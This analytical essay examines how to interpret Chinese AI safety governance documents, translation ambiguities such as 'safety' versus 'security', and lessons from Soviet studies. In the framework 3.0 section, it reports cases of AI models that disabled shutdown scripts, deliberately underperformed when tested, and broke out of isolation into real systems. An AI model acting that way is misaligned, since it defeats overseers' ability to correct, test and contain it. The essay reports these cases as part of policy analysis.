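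The second version, of September 2025, added the possibility that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the document's drafters had also begun to consider remedies. The drafters wanted people to make the final decision at critical stages of an AI system, and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing who wrote an explainer of the document, thought the attention to existential risks was one of its most important changes.

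TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) moved part of the problem from the future to the present. It now lists taking permissions nobody gave, deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing instructions as ordinary defects of AI models, alongside made-up answers and weak safeguards. A box describes models that disabled a shutdown script to go on with a task, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have a separate section and an appendix on managing their risks. The preface describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves better without waiting for people, and calls for vigilance in case the technology outruns human foresight and control.

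Other parts of the framework have barely changed. The 2024 drafters gave priority to innovative development, and the 2026 drafters still call it the first task. Both groups also count foreign export controls on chips and software among the safety risks of AI, which shows how broadly Chinese officials can use the term "safety." A reader who quotes only the passages on loss of control will make the document sound more like a Western safety paper than it is.

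The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, compared it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company, in a state television interview reprinted by the Hangzhou news site 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Sheehan and Singer concluded that the second version was meant mainly for a domestic audience. It came with an official English translation, and the first version was supposed to carry out a Chinese diplomatic initiative. But TC260 released the second version at a domestic cybersecurity event, not at the United Nations meetings a week later, and Chinese standards bodies had been acting on the first.

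The standards that follow are the better test of seriousness. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and within a year some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in force. But labelling was an easy case because the Party already cared about it. A required test for whether a model resists shutdown would be much stronger evidence. There has been some movement in that direction. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies asked developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, in guidelines that list "operational loss of control" as a risk.

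In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website (央广网), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre admitted that regular professional testing of safety guardrails was still missing and urgently needed. His admission is more informative than a boast would be, although he also has something to gain from pointing out a gap that his centre could fill.

### Who speaks for whom

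Chinese state media named different issuers for version 3.0 in Chinese and in English. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the announcement on Xinhua's website, named TC260 as the issuer and mentioned the research centres and companies that had helped with the drafting. Two days later, China Daily's English-language *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributed it to "the Chinese government". Anyone relying on the English article alone would have mistaken a standards committee's document for one issued by the government.

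Who publishes a text also matters. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote a commentary on the second version for the CAC's website. China Daily reported that he called the change a "major leap" and wrote that the framework should protect the long-term survival of humanity. Wang does not speak for the regulator, but its staff chose to publish his article, so they probably did not object to his reading.

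One sign that an idea has gained authority is that more senior people start using its wording. In 2021, ethical norms from the Ministry of Science and Technology called for AI to be always under human control. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the advisory body that published them. Five years later Xi used almost the same phrase in Shanghai. Two months after that, it appeared in the principles of framework 3.0, along with the monitoring, warning and emergency systems he had asked for in 2025. The phrase's appearance in the framework is easy to explain, since drafters routinely borrow from the leader. Whether Xi's wording came from the 2021 norms is less certain. Xue may have helped to spread the idea, but the phrase is common enough that Xi's speechwriters could have found it elsewhere.

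Ministries speak mainly for themselves. SCSP sorts them by whether they lean towards control or speed. The Ministry of State Security, whose minister published an essay on AI risks in September 2026, and the CAC lean towards control. The National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology lean towards speed, because they must carry out a national plan for more than 70% of the country to use AI agents and similar products by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Local officials want data centres and adoption figures to show their superiors. SCSP concedes that the camps overlap, and that the industry ministry helped to issue the rules on labelling. Still, like Grechko's opinion on Soviet missiles, a document from one ministry shows what one part of the leadership wants and leaves open who will prevail.

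The Chinese AI safety body that foreigners are most likely to meet is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which first appeared in public at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its founders describe it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and found that it was a network of existing organizations, with an address and telephone number at Tsinghua. Unlike the British and American institutes, which test models, CnAISDA showed few signs of taking on work inside China and mainly represented the country abroad, although some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, run their own tests. In 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had been competing to become the Chinese institute, and by forming a network the government avoided having to choose between them.

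CnAISDA's leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the exact relationship. They think the experts involved are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, and that the government backs them mostly because it wants a part in international discussions. A frank conversation with a CnAISDA member may therefore be poor evidence of Beijing's intentions, even if it shows what the member thinks. The network's standing may also be temporary. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, predicted that a new world AI organisation launched by China would replace CnAISDA as the main channel abroad. The principle on international cooperation in framework 3.0 names that organisation but not CnAISDA.

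The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further than any of these bodies in writing down what should happen when a model becomes dangerous. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework sets two thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model approaching a "yellow line" needs extra protection and oversight before work continues. One that crosses a "red line", for example by making it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents, could face limits on further development or release. The laboratory has state backing, so somebody in government has been willing to fund people who think in these terms. But it wrote the framework as a template for other developers and has no power to make them adopt it.

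### Companies and the meaning of silence

Chinese companies have made promises about safety, including an industry pledge that 17 of them signed in December 2024. There is less evidence of what they do. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the international safety commitments that governments and developers agreed in Seoul in 2024. SCSP thinks that a Chinese developer's most pressing worry is usually that its model will produce politically sensitive content and prompt the regulator to act against the company. Because a wrong answer about politics could end the business, it is hard for a company to put the risk of long-term catastrophe first.

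The South China Morning Post, citing a source, reported that DeepSeek has tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek has not published the results. If the report is right, the company did safety testing that most outsiders would otherwise have assumed it did not do. Like the pause in Soviet missile tests in 1958, the company's silence fits opposite explanations. A company might keep results private because they are embarrassing, because they would help attackers, or because officials prefer it that way, or it might have no results to publish.

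How much a company's silence about safety testing should count depends on how often companies that test publish their results. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a company runs serious tests. If only one in five companies that test would publish, silence should lower that probability to about 44%. If nine in ten would publish, silence should lower it to about 9%. American readers are used to leading laboratories that publish long safety reports with their models, so they may apply something like the second calculation to companies for which the first is more accurate.

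Government-linked testers have been more open in some areas. In November 2025 a research institute under the industry ministry reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from a model. An analyst can learn something from which topics these testers discuss publicly.

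Military silence about restraint calls for the same care. SCSP found little in the People's Liberation Army's published doctrine to suggest that anyone there favours restraint in AI. That is some evidence of the army's views, but armies rarely publish doubts about weapons they are trying to acquire. Soviet doctrine still promised victory in a nuclear war after secret studies had ruled it out.

### Scientists

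Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter article on three leading researchers, mainly argues that experts in China can speak fairly freely on subjects where the leadership has not yet settled its view. Once the Party has decided, a prominent scientist may have to repeat its line whether he believes it or not, so the date of a statement matters as well as its author. Logogram thinks talk of AI risk is very unlikely to be a show for foreigners, because most of the speeches it cites were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences, with no attempt to promote them abroad. A more likely kind of insincerity is that some experts want to be seen among the world's far-sighted scientists, which Logogram suspects most where their interest is recent and shallow.

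Outsiders can judge how seriously to take Chinese scientists' statements by comparing them with what the scientists' institutions spend. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He later said that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp, and he has called for as much investment in managing risks as in development. Yet his academy has not produced much safety research. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has been talking about safety for a shorter time, but his laboratory does some of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous abilities. On this evidence, Zhou's words deserve more weight. Logogram does point out, however, that a model his laboratory presents as safe by design seems to have gone through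 fairly standard training.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. That gives him a commercial reason to stress the risks, though he has done so for years.

The influence of Chinese AI safety experts is harder to judge than their sincerity. Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, told the World AI Conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xi had sent him a public letter of praise for his scientific work. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Fu Ying, who helped launch CnAISDA, is a former deputy foreign minister. These connections mean that such people can get a hearing, but not that anyone acts on what they say. SCSP judges that the scientists worried about frontier AI have much less institutional power than the security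 and industrial ministries. Outsiders would probably not know if one of these scientists did persuade the leadership, just as Western writers mostly missed Keldysh's influence on Brezhnev.

### Echoes

Much of what Chinese writers publish about advanced AI begins as a summary of American work. For *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a researcher on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays: Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, the scenario "AI 2027", and Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology". The last two probably reached more than a million Chinese readers each. Most of the readers came through technology accounts on WeChat, financial news sites and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. State-affiliated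 bodies took little part, with one state newspaper and one state-backed think tank among the sources.

Of the 61 sources, 85% were neutral towards the essay they described, but many were incomplete. Competition between the United States and China is central to all four essays, yet only 43% of the sources mentioned it, and only 18% of those on Amodei's essay did. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial service, published an almost complete translation of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's version replaced the Party with "large state entities". The researcher thinks writers and editors made these changes on their own initiative, since the originals are freely available in China and some sources did discuss the sensitive parts.

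These articles therefore presented Amodei to most Chinese readers as a thoughtful man worried about technology, with his views on the Party mostly removed. Such friendly coverage is poor evidence that Chinese readers would accept his plan for slowing down, which includes cutting off China's supply of chips.

A Chinese article that repeats a Western warning is also not independent evidence of the danger, and ten such articles may all draw on one essay. Official documents can repeat Western warnings too, because, as Sheehan has shown, Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers follow foreign debates and bring them into the drafting of regulations. Framework 3.0 attributes its cases of models that refused to shut down to "industry reports", without naming the models. Its case of a model that broke into outside systems closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. An American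 who cites these cases as Chinese confirmation of the risk may be citing what were originally American reports.

Foreign claims are still evidence about the people who repeat them. TC260's drafters had thousands to choose from, and they put these into a document that regulators will use to judge companies. We can learn more about the drafters' own thinking from what they added or changed than from what they copied. Work that began in China is also more informative than copied claims. Zhang Bo explains the weakness of today's AI through his own theory of three generations of the technology, and in 2022 he told a Chinese conference that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". Huang Tiejun wrote about a "superbrain" that might improve itself without limit in 2015, years before any of the four essays appeared, although he ended his article with a line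 from Alan Turing.

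## What gets lost in translation?

Most people in Washington who quote Chinese sources on AI read them in English, so a translator has already made some of the judgments for them. The most important is whether to translate *anquan* (安全) as "safety" or "security", since the word means both.

### One word, several policies

China's national standard for chatbots and similar services has *anquan* twice in its title. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, translates the first as "security" and the second as "safety", giving "Cybersecurity Technology - Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services". Both choices are sensible, but neither would lead an English reader to expect what the standard contains.

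Alex Colville explains in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that the list of risks companies must check for begins with violations of "core socialist values". Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must update it every month. One set of sample questions, written with help from a body involved in drafting the standard, treats the promotion of human rights as a possible threat to state power. In *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a draft standard on training data translated by CSET, the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, covers people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation and the censorship of criticism of the Party. The 2024 forerunner of the chatbot standard, which CSET also translated, required a check on the supply chain of the hardware that the models run on.

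*Anquan* can also mean the security of the state and of Party rule. Chinese policy advisers often repeat the Party saying 不发展是最大的不安全. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) translates it as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." With "safety" in place of "security", it would sound like advice to engineers that building faster makes systems safer.

Where the context does not settle the meaning of *anquan*, Sheehan writes "safety/security". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese texts for his newsletter ChinAI, does the same, as in the title *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The slash preserves the ambiguity of the Chinese but leaves the reader to work out the meaning. Chinese organisations that publish their own English versions often print both words. For example, the Chinese industry pledge of December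 2024 uses *anquan* once in its Chinese title and "AI safety and security" in English.

Colville thinks outsiders have read too much into that pledge. Ten of the signatories contributed to the chatbot standard, so he concludes they probably meant the same thing by *anquan* in both documents, with political security first. That doesn't follow, because a company can use a broad word differently in different documents. The companies' work on the standard does show that they knew the political meaning when they signed. The way to tell whether they also meant catastrophic risks is to look at what they test for.

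### A proposal for two words

In May 2026 a researcher at Wuhan University's school of cyber science proposed using separate Chinese words for safety and security. In *此安全非彼安全* ("This *anquan* is not that *anquan*"), Zhao (2026) suggests that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security. Chinese speakers already use *anbao* for guards and protective arrangements. Zhao rejected another candidate, *anfang* (安防), because it makes people think of burglar alarms and surveillance cameras.

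He borrows a simple distinction in which safety is about the harm a system may do to its surroundings and security is about the harm its surroundings may do to the system. The two affect each other, which he thinks is a reason to name them separately. Suppose a carmaker argues that its self-driving car has a safeguard against every hazard it has identified. An attacker who gets a false software update past the signature check could invalidate that argument. If the reviewers record this only as an *anquan* problem, they may recheck the list of hazards and never ask for evidence about the signatures.

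Zhao would not change the names of laws and existing standards. Writers would give the official term once, add the new one beside it, and put the English word in brackets at first use. He admits that the old usage may be too well established to change, and proposes starting with new papers, textbooks and glossaries. If *anbao* doesn't save people trouble, he expects it to die out.

Even if the change succeeds, it would help outsiders little. Zhao would not apply it to the official documents they most want to understand, and his distinction has no obvious place for censorship. For some years it might even add to the confusion, since *anquan* would mean "safety" in papers that followed him and either "safety" or "security" in the rest.

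His description of the problem is more useful to them. Chinese researchers know that safety and security differ, he writes, but they have no short, settled way to mark the difference. So it would be wrong to infer from the single word that Chinese officials cannot tell a rogue model from a hacked one. English speakers understand the difference between knowing a fact and knowing a person, though they use one verb for both where Germans choose between *wissen* and *kennen*.

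### One sentence, two translations

The most authoritative Chinese sentence on the subject is the clause on AI in the Party's Third Plenum decision of July 2024:

建立人工智能安全监管制度

Word for word, this is "establish artificial intelligence *anquan* supervision-and-regulation system". A translator could defend either of these versions:

- "Establish a regulatory system for AI safety."
- "Establish a supervision system for AI security."

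The "safety" translation suggests a body that tests models for dangerous abilities and might hold back a release. Britain's AI Security Institute would have a counterpart in it. Under the "security" translation, officials would inspect companies for hacking, leaks and dependence on foreign software, and perhaps no one would be responsible for a model that resisted shutdown without an attacker's help.

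The Party's official English version, "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", settles on "safety" and translates *jianguan* (监管) as "oversight". Chinese speakers use *jianguan* for what bank regulators do, so "oversight" makes the plan sound milder than it may be.

The neighbouring clauses help somewhat. Just before the AI clause, the official English has "food and drug safety", then "biosafety and biosecurity", then "the cybersecurity system". The Chinese uses *anquan* in all three. The official translators therefore translated the word in several ways within a few lines, and for biology they used both "safety" and "security". If they had done the same for AI, the English would have said "AI safety and security".

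Sheehan learns more from the clause's position in the decision. It appears in a passage on public security that also covers disaster relief, while a different section covers the content that generative AI produces. He concludes that *anquan* here refers to large-scale threats to the public rather than censorship. His argument for ruling out censorship is strong, because the drafters had another place for it. The neighboring clause on cybersecurity is harder to interpret. It could mean that AI *anquan* extends cybersecurity, or that the drafters thought AI *anquan* different enough to need its own clause. The term most likely means protecting the public from serious harm by AI, with or without an attacker, which neither English translation quite conveys.

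The official choice of "safety" has spread into English-language research. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) analysed Chinese documents in the original, but its introduction quotes the official English of this clause as a sign that China's leaders accept the need to govern AI risks.

### Control and general AI

*Kekong* (可控) means "controllable" but doesn't specify who has control. For years senior Party leaders have called for AI that is 安全、可靠、可控. This can be translated as "safe, reliable and controllable", which suggests engineers who can stop a model, or as "secure, dependable and under our control", which suggests an industry that foreign governments cannot cut off from its supplies. Sheehan thinks the context usually pointed to the second meaning. In other texts only the first fits. For example, *Translation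 of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026), a Chinese explainer of ethical principles for AI translated by the European standards project SESEC, includes the gloss "Control Remains with Humans".

*Shikong* (失控), the usual term for loss of control, does not specify who loses control or of what. People say it of a skidding car or an angry crowd. An instruction to 防范失控 could mean "prevent the loss of control over AI systems", which calls for testing whether models resist shutdown. It could also mean "keep things from getting out of hand", which would suit an official worried about rumours or unemployment. In the AI Safety Governance Framework, the passages on models that deceive their testers support the narrower meaning. Zhang Bo's complaint that people had "already lost control" of rudimentary machines fits the broader one, since he almost certainly did not mean that the machines had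 seized power.

Translators can render 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) as "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Zhao's English version of his paper uses "general-purpose AI", in a list with cars and medical devices. In a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Rebecca Arcesati reported that a Chinese vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, expected "artificial general intelligence" to merge with biological, physical and digital systems. Her fellow commentator, Rogier Creemers, described the same remarks as being about tools such as ChatGPT and their effect on work (Arcesati and Creemers, in *Chinese Assessments of AI*). An American who reads only Arcesati's account may conclude that Beijing has joined a race to AGI, while Creemers's account describes a government that wants versatile software in its factories and offices.

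Chinese organisations also make such choices for foreigners. CnAISDA, the network that represents China abroad on AI safety, has "Safety and Development" in its English name. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 ("China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), puts development first (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

### Two Russian words for deterrence

Americans who translated Russian had the same trouble with *bezopasnost'*, which also means both safety and security. The *Glossary of Arms Control Terms* (1988), from FBIS, the US government's service for translating foreign broadcasts and press, lists both "range safety" and "international security" under the word. It also lists "security system", with a warning that the Russian means "safety system".

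"Deterrence" caused a longer dispute. *Sderzhivanie* comes from a verb for holding something back, and *ustrashenie* comes from *strakh*, fear. Soviet writers mostly used *ustrashenie* for what the West did to them. The glossary translates it as "intimidation; deterrence", but it translates *strategiya ustrasheniya* as "strategy of intimidation" and lists "strategy of deterrence" as a rare meaning. So the same Soviet sentence about NATO could become an accusation of bullying or a neutral description of NATO's policy, depending on the translator.

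Soviet leaders practised what Americans called deterrence, but their military reference books did not use the term, which made it easy to think they had no such concept. Soviet positions could also conflict. In *Russian Concept of Deterrence in Contemporary and Classic Perspective* (Forsström, 2021), the edited proceedings of a Finnish seminar, the researcher Edward Geist recalls that Brezhnev called nuclear war unwinnable in 1977 while military doctrine still implied the opposite. Geist says this contradiction drove Garthoff and others to study the sources closely. Freedman, in *The Soviet Approach to Deterrence*, judges that Soviet and American thinking never came as close as Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary in the 1960s, had assumed, but that McNamara's critics exaggerated the gap.

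Russians still argue over the word *sderzhivanie*. *From Restraining to Deterring* (2024), a Russian proposal for a harder nuclear policy, calls it too mild and wants to replace it with *ustrashenie* to reawaken fear in Russia's adversaries. Because the proposal ties the new word to a new policy, a switch in official documents would be worth noticing. PONARS Eurasia's *Strategic Sderzhivanie* warns that the current term now covers coercion as well as deterrence, so the defensive-sounding word may mislead the Kremlin itself about how its actions look to others. *Evolution of Deterrent Thinking in USSR and Russia* (Cooley, Cooley and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 250 military documents and divides their treatment of deterrence into seven periods, so a dictionary entry from one period can mislead someone reading a document from another.

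### "We will bury you"

In November 1956 Khrushchev made his most famous threat, telling Western diplomats in Moscow *my vas pokhoronim*. His interpreter, Viktor Sukhodrev, correctly translated this as "we will bury you", but many listeners missed the allusion to Marx, who had written that capitalism produces its own gravediggers.

In June 1959 Khrushchev told the American politician Averell Harriman that he had meant "we will bury you" only "in an historical sense", according to the State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1959). He meant that communism would replace capitalism as a higher form of society. This explanation had not spread widely enough by that September, when Khrushchev toured the United States and the mayor of Los Angeles, Norris Poulson, told him at a banquet that he would never bury America. Khrushchev dropped his speech and attacked the mayor,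 partly in Ukrainian proverbs. His interpreter, Sukhodrev, who did not speak Ukrainian, was still telling the story to young diplomats thirty years later (Los Angeles Times (1989)).

Khrushchev had a reason to play down the threat to an American visitor, and at lunch that same day he told Harriman that a few Russian missiles could destroy all of Europe. The Party's congress in February 1956 is better evidence for his explanation, because it dropped the doctrine that war with the capitalist countries was inevitable. Anyone who knew this had good reason to hear his threat that November as a prophecy, though not to think him harmless.

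### Who chooses the texts

Information can be lost before translation begins, when someone chooses which documents to translate. The *Current Digest of the Soviet Press* took its articles from *Pravda*, *Izvestia* and whatever other newspapers and magazines its editors could get. David Engerman told ChinaTalk that real experts still wanted the Russian originals. The *Digest* could not include what the Soviet Union kept out of newspapers, such as the confidential military journal that later supported Hines's findings.

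Few people translate Chinese AI documents today, and their time is limited. Ding translated the key points of one official research institute's report on AI safety and security and asked readers for help with the rest. He had translated only half of another document, which is 40 pages long, when ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* appeared. CSET translates whole documents, but often late. The chatbot standard came out in April 2025 and took effect that November, but CSET's English version is dated May 2026. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* includes a set of guidelines on AI standards that took 15 months to appear in English.

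Editors can also present a few texts as a whole country's view. CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* combines an article by a professor and a master's student, a white paper from a research institute, the vice minister's remarks and the report of a cabinet meeting on rural development. Arcesati called them "a glimpse" of Chinese debates. Creemers went further, saying the four together sketched "the parameters of China's approach". The gloomiest claims about American power came from the professor and the student, whose views don't commit any institution.

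Even if every translation is perfect, the choice of what to translate can badly distort readers' sense of how common a topic is. Suppose that Chinese official bodies publish 1,000 documents on AI in a year and 20 of them discuss loss of control. A project focused on AI safety translates 30 documents, including 15 of those 20. Its readers will think that half of Chinese official documents on AI discuss loss of control, when only 2% do. A project focused on the Chinese army could make its readers equally wrong in the other direction.

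Siddiqui and colleagues tried to avoid this by setting rules for what to include. They took national-level documents, mostly from 2023 or later, and left out international declarations, to see what each government tells people at home. Their 44 documents include roughly twice as many from China as from the United States. They found at least moderate agreement between the two countries on every major category of risk except privacy. But one of their two sources of government documents was a report on AI safety in China by the safety organisation Concordia AI, so some of the selection had happened before their rules applied. They also did not measure how often two people would label the same passage the same way, although two researchers judged each case of overlap separately and discussed their disagreements.

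### What machines can do

Software could make up for the shortage of translators. Anyone can now get a fluent English version of a Chinese regulation within seconds, but there is little measured evidence of how far to trust it. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (January 2026) deals with a very different kind of Chinese. *POLIS-Bench* (2025) is closer, since it tests how well language models find and interpret clauses in Chinese and English policy documents, propose solutions and judge compliance. After extra training on such tasks, a small open model matched or beat strong commercial ones at lower cost.

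These results suggest that models can find the relevant parts of a regulation, but *POLIS-Bench* does not test translation. It scores answers partly by how closely they match a reference answer in content and wording, which would be a poor way to judge translations of the sentence from the Third Plenum. "AI safety" and "AI security" differ by one word, so two translations that imply different policies could get nearly the same mark. If the reference translation used one of the words, a model would also lose marks for pointing out that both were possible.

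Obvious machine errors do little harm. The published transcript of Geist's remarks, which reads like speech recognition output, refers to a "tulip speech" by "Bryson", and a specialist will recognise this as Brezhnev's speech at Tula. But when a fluent translation wrongly uses "safety", nothing alerts the reader to the mistake.

### What a reader without Chinese can check

In *Lost in translation*, Stefan Messingschlager, a historian of modern China, argues that Western governments have plenty of language skill but too little context. His example is Xi's 2021 campaign for "common prosperity" (共同富裕). The English phrase is accurate, yet Western headlines announced a Maoist turn while Chinese officials were insisting that the policy was "not egalitarianism" and "not robbing the rich". The officials' statements are weaker evidence than he suggests, because a government planning to take more from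 the rich would also have reassured them. Messingschlager is also an academic arguing that governments should use academics more, and he offers no measurements. But he points out that Western governments were slow to see China's drive to make its own semiconductors, although Chinese sources had announced it long before and no better translation was needed to see it.

People who read no Chinese can still check a good deal. They can search the original for 安全 and see whether the translation uses several different English words for it. CSET makes this easy by printing links to each Chinese text and an archived copy. They can compare the official English with an independent translation, since differences usually mark places where a translator had to make a choice. They can ask a language model for every defensible reading of a clause instead of the best one, and then look at the clauses around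 it. They can also find the date of the translation, and any note that it is an excerpt, in a minute.

Readers can also search older documents to check whether a phrase is new. Such a search would have shown that "common prosperity" did not begin in 2021. But a search can't show whether officials in Beijing take the phrase as an order or as a courtesy. For that, a reader has to ask someone who has spent years with such documents or among the people who write them, and asking two such people is safer.

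## What does fieldwork in China add?

Fieldwork means learning about a country from its people as well as its documents. An analyst can interview officials and engineers, visit laboratories, survey a profession or live in the country for years. Some analysts also take part in *Track II* dialogues, unofficial meetings at which experts from rival countries talk without committing their governments. Western analysts of the Soviet Union could do very little of this inside the country, so they began by learning from people who had left.

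### The Harvard interviews

In June 1950 Harvard's Russian Research Center agreed to study Soviet society for the US Air Force, which was mainly interested in the country's defences. Over the following year a team conducted 764 interviews with refugees, most of them in West Germany, by Brandenberger's count in *A Background Guide to Working with the HPSSS Online*. More than 2,800 people also filled in questionnaires, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Research Center Studies Soviet Social System* (1953). The psychologist Raymond Bauer, who designed the study with the sociologist Alex Inkeles, told the newspaper that the refugees liked to reminisce and that his team tried to hold each interview to 12 hours.

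The refugees feared for relatives at home, so the team never learned their names or recorded their voices. An interviewer took notes, left the room from time to time and dictated a summary in English, which German typists transcribed. These precautions probably made the refugees franker, but they also mean that historians cannot check any refugee's story or recover the exact words.

The refugees were a very unrepresentative sample of the Soviet population. Most were former prisoners of war, forced labourers or Nazi collaborators who had avoided going home. Men outnumbered women by almost three to one, and about 80% had been arrested or had a relative who had been. Because they had good reason to condemn the Soviet Union, their praise of it is better evidence than their complaints. Yet Brandenberger notes that many held socialist views on economic and social questions and that only a small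 minority were thoroughly anti-Soviet.

Joseph Berliner, an economist who had worked on the project, later conceded that the share of refugees who accepted the regime's norms could not be used to estimate the share of Soviet citizens who did. Scholars still widely accepted the findings. According to MIT Libraries (2011), later researchers have challenged the project's main book in a few cases but still cite it constantly. Millar (1984), in *Politics, Work and Daily Life in the USSR*, wrote that the results had held up after the release of new Soviet data and the opening of the country to foreign visitors in the 1950s. A harder test came in 1991 and 1992, when pollsters could question people in their own country. More than four-fifths wanted the state to keep heavy industry, as the refugees had forty years earlier.

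Millar directed a successor, the Soviet Interview Project. In 1983 and early 1984 its interviewers questioned 2,793 recent emigrants to the United States, most of them Jewish, because Jews had the best chance of getting permission to leave. The team looked for ways to measure the bias. Husbands and wives questioned separately largely agreed about their housing and income. The emigrants reported an average of 13.5 square metres of living space per person, against 12.9 in official figures, and a working week of 40 hours, against 40.6. Emigrants who felt strongly Jewish answered differently from the others on ethnic discrimination, but not on private farming or public medical care.

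Millar warned readers not to treat percentages from his sample as percentages of the Soviet population. Differences between groups in the sample are safer to generalize. Suppose emigrants of every age were 20 points more critical than the people they left behind. If 70% of young emigrants and 50% of old ones were critical, the figures at home would be 50% and 30%, and the gap between young and old would be the same. This comparison fails if discontented young people were much more likely to leave than discontented old people.

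The main finding was that by the 1980s the young and well educated were the least satisfied with the Soviet system, although by their own account they got more than their share of its material benefits. Harvard's interviewers had earlier found the same group the most supportive. Economic statistics could not have shown that the system was losing the support of the people who gained most from it.

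Neither project could show what the Politburo would do. The emigrants knew about schools, shops and factories, and Soviet officials refused to let out people they did not want Western intelligence to question.

### Americans in Soviet universities

No American studied at a Soviet university between 1936 and 1958. A 1958 agreement started regular exchanges, and over the next 17 years a little more than 1,000 American scholars spent between two months and two academic years in the Soviet Union, according to *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, a history written from the American organisers' side.

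Soviet officials controlled the programme closely. From 1958 to 1969 they refused 55 of the 390 young scholars nominated by the Americans. They sent most of the others to universities in Moscow and Leningrad, although most Soviet research took place in the institutes of the Academy of Sciences. For 1973-74 they accepted 38 young scholars and placed one in the Academy. They were most sensitive about contemporary politics and foreign policy, the subjects that interested Washington most. The Harvard Crimson reported that an exchange of professors between Harvard and Leningrad largely left out current politics.

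Visitors could also get into trouble through no fault of their own. In the summer of 1960, while a Moscow court was trying the pilot of the U-2 spy plane, the Soviet government expelled six Western exchange scholars. In 1963 the KGB arrested Frederick Barghoorn, a Yale professor, without justification.

The Americans still learned things they could not have read. They had agreed to deal with the Ministry of Higher Education, which turned out to have little authority. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* records four times when the ministry accepted an American and the Foreign Ministry then refused him a visa. The organisers did not work out which committee controlled access until the fourth year. The scholars generally came home more critical of the Soviet system, though their ideas about it had become less abstract. This is some evidence against the suspicion that living in a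 rival country makes people soft on its government, but the organisers had reason to stress the scholars' criticism.

### Access to China now

Far more Americans have lived in China than ever lived in the Soviet Union. *Sino Is the New Soviet*, published in the SAIS Observer, a student newspaper at Johns Hopkins University, reports that an average of more than 13,000 American students a year were in China between 2009 and 2018. A single year's group was more than ten times as large as the whole Soviet exchange, although many of these students went only to learn the language. The number collapsed during the pandemic. By the 2022-23 school year, the number of American students in Japan, Korea and Taiwan had passed earlier levels, but the number in China had not recovered.

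In November 2023 Xi offered to invite 50,000 young Americans over five years, which would be 10,000 a year, fewer than before the pandemic. Sergey Radchenko, a historian of both China and the Soviet Union, told the newspaper that foreigners found it easier to enter Chinese archives under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, and that researchers now hesitate to interview people for fear of getting them into trouble.

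China's 2023 anti-espionage law has added to that fear. Messingschlager writes in a Lowy Institute article that the law puts even routine exchanges with foreigners under suspicion. Chinese citizens therefore have a reason to avoid foreign researchers even if the police never enforce the law against either group.

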